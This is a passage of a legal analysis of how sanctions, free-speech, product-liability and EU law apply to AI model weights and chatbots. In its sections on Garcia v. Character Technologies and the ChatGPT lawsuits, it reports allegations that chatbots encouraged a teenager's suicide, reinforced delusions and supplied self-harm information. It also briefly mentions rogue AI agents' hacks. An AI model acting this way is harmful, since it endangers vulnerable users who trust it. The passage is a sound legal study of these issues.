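OFAC interprets the exemption to cover only materials that already exist in full when the deal takes place, and its Iran rules don't exempt software that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Finished weights meet the first condition, but a model's answers don't, because they don't exist until the customer sends a prompt. Closed weights are subject to the EAR, so they fall outside the exemption if they count as software. A developer that posts its weights for everyone, including people in Iran, takes them out of the EAR and has a reasonable claim to the exemption. The claim is much weaker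 for a developer that sells an Iranian company access to a closed model.

Judges have sometimes read the exemption more broadly. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on it when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, because the restrictions would have cut Americans off from other people's videos. A chatbot user could make a similar argument about text, though a chatbot generates its text rather than delivering something people have already made, as TikTok does.

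Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, argued that Fable 5 qualifies as informational material. A Harvard Law Review essay calls this arguable. The main obstacle is that the Berman Amendment, which protects informational material, limits the sanctions statute, while the Commerce Department acted under the export control statute. The closest equivalent in the export rules is the exclusion for published technology and software. The essay suggests that this exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the controls, but Anthropic had given the public access to its models without publishing the weights.

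### Which safety rules would survive

Even if the Supreme Court held that weights are speech, the government could still regulate their release, though how far it could go would depend on the kind of rule.

If Congress banned publishing any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, the level of scrutiny could depend on what the test measures. If it measures whether the model can break into computers by itself, the ban is aimed at what the file makes a machine do, as in *Corley*, and intermediate scrutiny should apply. If it measures whether the model gives clear instructions for growing a pathogen, the harm depends on a person reading the instructions and acting on them. A developer would argue that Congress was restricting content, which would require strict scrutiny. The government would reply that it was restricting a machine that produces instructions on demand, and it is unclear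 who would win.

Intermediate scrutiny still requires evidence. The Sixth Circuit, following the Supreme Court, said the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural", and the rule must reduce them directly. Test results on the particular model would be good evidence, and a count of its training operations would be much weaker. A ban would also be hard to defend if an equally capable model were available from a foreign website. But judges often defer to the government on national security. The Supreme Court did so in 2025, when it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

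A narrow ban on publishing the weights of models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. It might even survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the government would have to explain why a milder measure, such as requiring developers to remove the dangerous ability before release, wouldn't work. A ban on all large open-weight models would be in serious doubt under either standard.

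Requiring a licence before weights are released looks milder than a ban but could be easier to challenge. The Ninth Circuit quoted a Supreme Court ruling that even where the government may prohibit a form of speech outright, it may not leave permission to an official's "boundless discretion". That principle still binds other courts, although the Ninth Circuit's opinion doesn't. RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* lists the safeguards the judges wanted: a short, fixed delay and a quick appeal to a court, where the censor has to justify the refusal.

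In 2002, in a case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that a licensing scheme unrelated to content doesn't need all of these procedures, as long as it has adequate standards and courts can review the decisions. A licence for weights could satisfy either the original rule or this looser one if Congress published the test scores that justify refusal, gave officials 30 days to decide and let the release go ahead if they missed the deadline. A secret letter like the one Anthropic received in June, which gave no standard the company could meet, would be far harder to defend if it stopped a developer from publishing weights.

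The government could require developers to run certain tests and report the results before publishing, but leave them free to publish whatever the results. This only delays the release, so it should survive intermediate scrutiny if the tests are relevant and don't take long. But if the tests cost $5 million, the university laboratory could never publish its arithmetic network, and a court might treat the duty as a ban on publication by small developers. Congress could avoid this by limiting the duty to the most capable models. If a developer has to pass the tests before it can publish, the duty is a licensing requirement, and the stricter rules on licences apply.

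A rule requiring companies to protect their closed weights from theft is the easiest to defend against a free speech challenge, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing their own work. A developer that keeps its weights secret is not trying to say anything with them. The rule would raise a free speech problem only if it also prevented the developer from later releasing the model, which BIS's 2025 security guidelines do not do.

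## Product liability in the United States: when a model counts as a product

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the company that made or sold the product that hurt them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If a faulty valve makes a water heater explode, the maker is liable even if it ran its factory carefully.

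American courts developed this rule state by state, largely from the 1960s on. They reasoned that the maker is best placed to find the danger and can spread the cost over all its customers. Most states draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Because the Restatements are not statutes, each state's courts decide how much of them to adopt.

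### The definition of a product

Strict liability applies only to products. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible personal property. Services do not count, even when a company sells them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida ruling about a chatbot, quotes section 19.

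A downloaded weight file is not tangible in the ordinary sense, so it would have to qualify as a product by analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because the developer makes one design, distributes identical copies and leaves recipients to use them. The word "commercially" may exclude a university that posts a research model. It probably doesn't exclude a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid hosting.

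Strict liability also generally covers only injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and the relevant cases involve deaths and injuries. If a fraudster uses a stolen model to cheat a pensioner out of money, the pensioner's strict liability claim would probably fail even if weights were clearly a product, because the loss is purely financial.

### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

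Two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the American publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the physical book was a product, but its contents were not. The paper and binding had no defect, so the strict liability claim failed. The judges worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books.

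The readers had relied on several cases about charts for pilots. In 1981, the Ninth Circuit treated a chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The chart showed two views of the approach that seemed to be at the same scale, although one covered 3 miles and the other 15. In 1985, the court upheld a verdict against the same company, Jeppesen, over a crash in Alaska, even though the company had accurately copied a faulty landing procedure from the government.

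The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

Weights are closer to the chart because people use them without reading them, the same reason that applies in the free speech debate. But a chatbot's answer about mushrooms is much like a page of the guide. A model therefore combines an instrument with the text it produces, and the text usually causes the harm.

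### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company after Google refused, on safety grounds, to release a chatbot they had built there. The app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until mid-2024.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character Technologies' chatbot app in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024, but he found it a few days later. He told a character that he could come home to her right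 away, the character encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024.

The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was speech. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy.

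Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products and have split over online platforms. She relied on a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product for the purposes of that claim. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaint listed several such defects, including that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and presented characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

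The line is hard to draw for the chatbot's stutter. An age check is ordinary code, but a chatbot's stutter is part of the text it produces. The complaint attributed the stutter to programming. In a language model, it may come from training, in which case the defect is partly in the weights.

Conway accepted that the companies could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment covers, without showing how the two were alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI. Conway declined to call the output speech at that stage, so the companies could have raised the argument again.

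She let most of the other claims continue, including negligence and failure to warn, but dismissed one for intentionally causing emotional distress. On negligence, she held that the companies owed a duty of care because they had released an app with foreseeable risks they could control.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the companies failed to get permission for an early appeal. A January 2026 court filing disclosed that they had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury decided whether the app was defective. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges can follow or ignore it.

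### Rulings and lawsuits since Garcia

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will matter. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as part of a trend, since a federal court in California had already examined social media platforms feature by feature and allowed product claims over some of those features. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, because surviving a motion to dismiss is a low bar.

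By contrast, a California state court was unwilling to extend product liability to the design features of social media platforms in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, so the plaintiffs won on negligence alone, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The case did not involve a chatbot, but the features resembled the design choices in *Garcia*.

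The largest group of chatbot cases is against OpenAI. In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about self-harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October and expected them to join the group.

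The coordination order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. An April 2026 order in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, does not decide this either. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to pause the case while a related state case continued.

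Plaintiffs are hedging against a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases, Adam Raine's parents claim defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so they would still have the negligence claims after such a ruling. OpenAI's defence is largely about causation. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal for years before using it.

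Google faces similar suits over its Gemini chatbot. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google argued, in a case about a man's suicide, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability. This is a good reason not to treat each answer as a product, but a weaker reason to exempt the model or the app, because a machine that behaves unpredictably can still be badly designed.

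### What exactly is the product

In *Garcia* the product was the app, but a plaintiff could instead claim that the product is the weights, the hosted service (the running model and the company's filters and monitoring) or a single answer. The choice affects whether strict liability applies and what the plaintiff has to prove.

| Alleged product | Whether it is likely to count | Design claim | Warning claim |
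| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Uncertain, because they qualify only by analogy | The developer should have trained the model differently | The warning reaches the firm that downloads the file, but perhaps not its customers |
| The application | Yes, where courts follow *Garcia*, for features other than content | The company should have added age checks or reporting tools | The company can warn users and parents on screen |
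| The hosted service | Doubtful, because services are not products | The company should have filtered or monitored conversations | The company can add warnings as it learns of new dangers |
| A single answer | Unlikely, because of *Winter* | The model should have given a different answer | The answer itself should have included a caution |

The law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is present in every copy. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

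If a single answer were the product, a plaintiff could call a dangerous mistake a manufacturing defect, because the developer designed the model to answer correctly and this answer was wrong. Developers would then be strictly liable for many errors, which is one reason courts are likely to resist the idea. If the weights are the product, a manufacturing defect would have to be something like a corrupted download, since every sound copy contains the same numbers. Claims about weights will therefore concern design and warnings.

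A warning claim also requires proof that a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger, and Conway accepted this as sufficient at that stage. Such a claim would be harder to bring against a developer that only released weights, because a supplier can often rely on a knowledgeable business customer to warn the public. If the developer posted a notice that its model tends to agree with users who express suicidal thoughts, and a start-up built a companion app on the model without passing the notice on, the claim against the start-up would be much stronger than the claim against the developer.

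### A safer design for weights

Under the Restatement (Third), a plaintiff claiming a design defect must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk. Some states require less of plaintiffs. Florida's supreme court refused in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design, and juries there can ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

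In a lawsuit over a car, an engineer can testify that a stronger fuel tank would have cost $11 more. Because no expert can identify a model weight that should have been 0.3 rather than 0.4, the alternative design would have to be a different way of producing the weights. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or test it for longer and retrain it where it fails. The plaintiff would also need evidence that the change would have prevented the injury, which may mean retraining a model or finding a comparable one.

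Whether an alternative is reasonable depends on its costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a safety measure is worth taking if:

cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion, and refusal training would halve that chance. The expected benefit of the training is $5 million (0.0005 × $10 billion). If the training costs $3 million, including any loss of usefulness, omitting it looks unreasonable.

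Now suppose the developer posts the weights, and nine in ten of the people who might cause the disaster would fine-tune the refusals away. The expected benefit falls to $500,000, so the same safeguard no longer passes the test. The developer could then defend itself by arguing that the safeguard is too easy to remove, which is perverse because the model is more dangerous in this form.

Filtering the training data might be harder to undo. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without certain biological texts resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that material. The models could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. A plaintiff could offer filtering as an alternative design, though the experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

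Keeping model weights on a server may be the most effective alternative to releasing them. This would change how the model is distributed but leave the numbers in the file the same, so a court that looks for a defect in the file might find none, even if the decision to publish it was reckless.

### Weights inside another company's product

Many firms build their products on weights that another company released. Under the component rule that Conway applied, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

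Garcia used this rule against Google. She claimed that the model underlying Character.AI had begun at Google and Google had provided essential chips and cloud services. Conway held that making similar technology publicly available would not make Google a component supplier. But she let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development and had tailored its services to the company. Since the alleged defect was the humanlike nature of the app's language model, Conway was willing, at least provisionally, to consider that a model could be a defective component.

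Suppose a developer posts a general-purpose model and a start-up uses it in a counselling app for teenagers. If the developer did nothing else, it is liable only if the weights themselves are defective. The developer would argue that weights are like steel or sand, which are not defective just because someone chose them for the wrong job. This is persuasive if the start-up simply picked an unsuitable model. It is less persuasive if the model encourages self-harm in whatever app uses it, because that would suggest a defect in the weights themselves.

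If the developer also sent engineers to adapt the model to the app, it could be liable for a defect in the combination even if each part was sound. Giving some technical help is not enough. Conway cited a case in which the court did not consider a company's joint design of car seats with a carmaker to be substantial participation.

Fine-tuning by the start-up would help the developer. The older Restatement, which Florida follows, requires the product to reach the user without substantial change. A start-up that strips out the refusals has changed the product substantially. If it only trains the model on the names of local clinics, the change is unrelated to the injury. Plaintiffs will also argue that developers should expect fine-tuning, because they release weights partly so that others can fine-tune them.

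The start-up may end up bearing the whole cost. Cooley warns that when companies run open-weight models themselves, the developer may not have promised to cover their losses from harmful outputs. If the start-up has no money, the family's only realistic target is the developer that gave the model away.

### The case for negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require a court to decide what the product is, because negligence applies to conduct, including providing a service. A jury can consider how the company tested the model, what it knew about the dangers and why it released the model anyway. Negligence suits open weights especially well, since releasing them may itself be the careless act. It also suits hosted models, where much of the protection comes from monitoring after launch. The verdict in *K.G.M.* shows that plaintiffs can win on negligence.

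Strict liability for a defective design is similar to negligence. A jury that weighs an alternative design's costs against its benefits is deciding something close to whether a careful company would have adopted it. Strict liability and negligence claims over model weights would therefore often lead to the same result, and whether weights count as a product would matter less than the amount of litigation over the question suggests.

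There are still reasons to prefer strict liability. Injured people have little access to a developer's test results and internal discussions, although they can demand documents once a case is under way. If the whole industry tests poorly, a developer can argue that it met the usual standard, though courts don't have to accept this. California's rule on the burden of proof also gives plaintiffs a real advantage. But a developer facing strict liability for every harmful output might make its model refuse to answer useful questions about medicine or mental health.

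*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, suggests that strict liability is unlikely to extend to language models and that the negligence claims will probably depend on causation. Causation is hard to prove when the chatbot only talked with a person who then decided to act, and harder still when the victim never used the model. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

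Negligence seems a better basis than strict liability for claims about releasing weights. Strict liability is more useful when a company sells a finished app to the public, because the company controls the whole design and users have little chance of discovering the app's faults.

### The AI LEAD Act and the autumn 2026 proposals

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. The sponsors believe this would force companies to design with safety in mind (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

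Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary defines an AI system as "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that uses machine learning or similar methods and can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition would make the dispute over whether weights are software or data much less important. Because it includes systems that only facilitate these outputs, it probably also covers a weight file that needs inference code to run.

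PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill combines negligence with strict liability. It would also restrict unfair waivers, which matters because AI companies' terms commonly disclaim responsibility for what their models do.

The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue within four years, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. It would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, which the firm thinks could be unfair to defendants. States could keep their own rules unless these conflicted with the federal ones, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI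 Developers*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

At the end of August 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction. It lapses with the current Congress in January, when Durbin also leaves the Senate. Hawley or someone else could reintroduce it.

In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by out-of-control AI agents. The effect on open weights would depend on whether a maker is liable for any misuse or only for misuse it could have prevented. A company can't prevent the misuse of weights it has already posted, so it might stop releasing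 its most capable models if it were liable for any misuse.

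## Product liability in the European Union: software, information and open weights

American courts are deciding case by case whether software is a product, but European legislators have already decided that it is. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and lists software among those products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026. (The original text started a day later, until the European Union corrected it in May 2026.)

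Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. As with strict liability in the United States, they can't claim for purely financial loss. A company can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

### Software or information

The directive doesn't define software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that the drafters deliberately left it undefined. The best guidance is in recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law. Judges use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals can't override them.

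Under recital 13, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it is stored on a device or used through the cloud. Software developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers. But information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to "the content of digital files", such as e-books, or to "mere source code".

Weights could fall under either half of this recital. In a hosted chatbot they are part of an AI system, which is software. Since the method of supply makes no difference, it would be odd if the same weights stopped being software when someone downloaded them. The recital also refers to software's capacity to cause damage "through its execution". Weights do harm only when a computer runs them, whereas an e-book does harm when someone reads it and acts on it.

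A developer would reply that a bare weight file contains no program and does nothing until separate inference code loads it. The recital mentions AI systems but not AI models, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes the two. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and a list of numbers is not code in the usual sense. *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, also reads the exclusion broadly, placing the content of digital files, including source code, outside the directive.

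The developer could also point out that the directive treats files for 3D printers and other machine tools as products because they control a machine that makes a physical object. Weights control a computer in a similar way, but the result is usually text. The developer would argue that legislators would have listed other files that control machines if they had wanted to cover them.

The software reading seems stronger, though no court has ruled on the point. The word "mere" suggests that source code is excluded only as text for people to read, and a program is still a product when people run it. Developers who post weights expect people to run them.

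Suppose someone downloads a model to a laptop, runs it with a free program and is injured by following the model's medical advice. If the weights are software, the victim can sue the developer without proving negligence. If the weights are information, the developer has not supplied a product and the free program is not defective, so the victim would have to prove negligence under national law.

The classification matters much less when a company builds the weights into an app. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", integrated into a product, so weights might count as a component even if they are only information on their own. Either way, the company that sells the app is liable for the whole app.

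### Hosted models and their answers

Under the directive, software supplied as a cloud service is a product, but "services as such" are not. The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing the two by asking who is using the software, much as a person driving their own car differs from a taxi passenger. It would consider who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who types the prompts and who checks the results.

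Under this test, a companion chatbot is a product because the customer uses it. If a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the hospital is the user and provides the patient with a service. The patient can still sue the developer, for whom the system is a product. The institute calls its test tentative because the EU's highest court, the CJEU, will have to decide what separates a product from a service.

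A developer may also argue that the harm came from an answer, which is information. In 2021 the CJEU refused to apply product liability to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The institute would extend this protection to an AI system that displays someone else's mistaken recipe, but not to one that generates the recipe itself, because the system's purpose is to generate text. On the institute's view, a chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms could make it a defective product in Europe, although an American court following *Winter* might excuse the same advice.

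### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, who it is for and whether it keeps learning after release. Adding warnings is not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

Unlike American law, the directive doesn't divide defects into faults of manufacture, design and warning. The institute thinks a victim may not need to show that the developer could have built the software differently, which is hard to show for weights. Lawyers disagree about whether judges may weigh the cost of a safer design against its benefits.

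A language model can make a harmful mistake without being defective, since the public can't expect it to be right every time. Patients can probably expect an AI medical assistant not to approve a lethal combination of drugs. It is harder to say what the public expects of a general-purpose weight file, which most people would never download.

Developers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence should rarely work for well-known failures such as inventing facts, but it might work for a dangerous behaviour that no existing test could have found.

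### Control after release

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product is under its control. A company that hosts its model clearly has this control. The directive doesn't require updates, but the law firm Freshfields points out that liability for missing ones might have the same effect as requiring them.

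The definition of control includes "the ability to supply software updates". Read literally, this leaves the developer of an open-weight model in control of copies it can't reach, because it can post a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Recital 51 reduces the developer's exposure by excusing a manufacturer when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. The developer most at risk is therefore one that learns of a dangerous flaw and doesn't post a fix.

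### When fine-tuning makes a new product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where no other safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
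- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

Training a general model to advise patients probably meets both conditions, while teaching it the names of local clinics probably meets neither. But if the developer's risk assessment foresaw medical fine-tuning, the change may not be substantial. A developer that thought carefully about misuse could then find it harder to pass responsibility to the fine-tuner than one that never considered it.

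A manufacturer also has control over modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and most open-weight licences allow people to modify the model. A victim could therefore argue that every fine-tuned version is under the developer's control.

Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another component just by making it technically possible or not forbidding it. A licence goes further because it gives permission, but courts will probably still require the manufacturer to have approved the particular modification. Otherwise a commercial developer could be liable for a modified model it had never seen, such as WormGPT, a version of an open model used by criminals.

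### Proving the case

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents that explain its records. Freshfields warns that disclosure could extend to source code, though judges must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

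The judge must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is found defective and the damage is typical of such defects, the judge must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

The most important presumption for AI covers cases too technically complex to prove in the usual way. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and victims don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna and one of the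 institute's authors, called the complexity presumption a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national judges will apply it.

Evidence is easier for a victim to gather when the model's weights are open, because an expert can download the same file, repeat the victim's prompts and see how often the model makes the dangerous mistake. With a hosted model, the company may have replaced the version that caused the harm, so the victim depends on the company's records.

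### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, change and pass on. Many open-weight models might not qualify, because their developers keep the training code private or forbid some uses.

However, a developer with no commercial purpose doesn't need the exclusion, because under the directive a product reaches the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a research model under a restrictive licence is therefore safe from these claims. A company that releases weights commercially can't avoid liability by choosing a fully open licence.

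Commercial activity can include giving a product away. Recital 26 mentions goods that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign, and recital 14 treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid hosting is probably acting commercially, even if it posts them on an open repository. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tentatively reaches a similar view about free tools on a business's website.

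According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the directive applies fully when open-weight models are part of a commercial offering or when someone builds them into a product that earns money. The claim about products is true for the company that sells the product, but under recital 15 the original developer is not liable if its own release was non-commercial.

The recitals don't settle whether a company is engaged in a commercial activity when it posts a research model in the hope that this will help it recruit engineers, but sells nothing connected with the model.

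### A medical assistant built on free weights

Suppose a French company posts the weights of a general-purpose model free of charge. A Dutch start-up fine-tunes the model on medical texts and sells it to the public as an assistant. The assistant tells a patient that she can safely combine two drugs, and she suffers internal bleeding. Both companies released their products after the new rules took effect.

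The start-up is the easier company to sue. It sold the assistant under its own name, so it is the manufacturer and is liable for a defect in any part, including weights it didn't train. The assistant may also count as a medical device, in which case a judge would presume it was defective if it broke a relevant safety rule.

Whether the French company is also liable depends on why it released the weights and where the error came from.

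| Reason for the release | Source of the error | Who is liable to the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No commercial activity | The original weights or the fine-tuning | The start-up only |
| To win customers for paid hosting | The original weights | The start-up, and the French company if the weights were defective |
| To win customers for paid hosting | The fine-tuning | The start-up only, unless the French company controlled the fine-tuning |

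Experts can trace the error by testing both models on the two drugs. If the original model produces a warning against the combination and the fine-tuned one produces a recommendation for it, the French company has good evidence that the defect arose later. If both produce a recommendation, the French company can still argue that the weights were adequate for general use and that the fault lay in the start-up's decision to use them for medical advice. The directive gives component makers a defence when the defect is due to the design of the finished product.

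The difference matters most if the start-up runs out of money. Suppose the patient loses €600,000 and the start-up can pay only €100,000. If both companies are liable, she can recover the other €500,000 from the French company, which can try to get some of it back from the start-up. Bertuzzi suggests that AI companies may use their licences to stop firms like the start-up from passing costs back to them. The directive expressly allows this for small software makers, but such a clause can't reduce what either company owes the patient.

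If the release was non-commercial, the patient can't get the remaining €500,000 under the directive. She could sue the French company for negligence under national law, but she wouldn't have the directive's help with evidence. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims over AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing back separate AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

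### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

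Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. This may let them treat software as a product, but it is less likely to let them give the patient the new presumptions if national law has nothing similar.

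National laws will also differ in some respects. Finland intends to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier for victims to use. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that wording, because the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient.

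Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom does not, and still uses a 1987 law based on the old directive. That law doesn't mention software, so a patient in Glasgow harmed by the same assistant would first have to persuade a judge that the assistant was a product.

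## Copyright: whether weights contain copies and whether anyone owns them

Copyright lets the author of an original work, such as a song, a photograph or a program, stop others from copying it. Songwriters and photographers argue that model weights contain copies of their work, which could let them stop a developer from storing or distributing the weights. Developers may want to claim copyright in the weights to control who copies them and on what conditions. One claim can succeed without the other. For example, a court could decide that a weight file contains an unlawful copy of a pop song and that nobody owns copyright in the file as a whole.

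### How a model memorises a song

A model mostly learns general patterns from its training data, but it sometimes learns a particular text so well that it can reproduce it. This is called memorisation, and it happens mainly in large models. Researchers suspect that the usual cause is repetition in the training data. For example, the lyrics of a hit song may appear on hundreds of websites.

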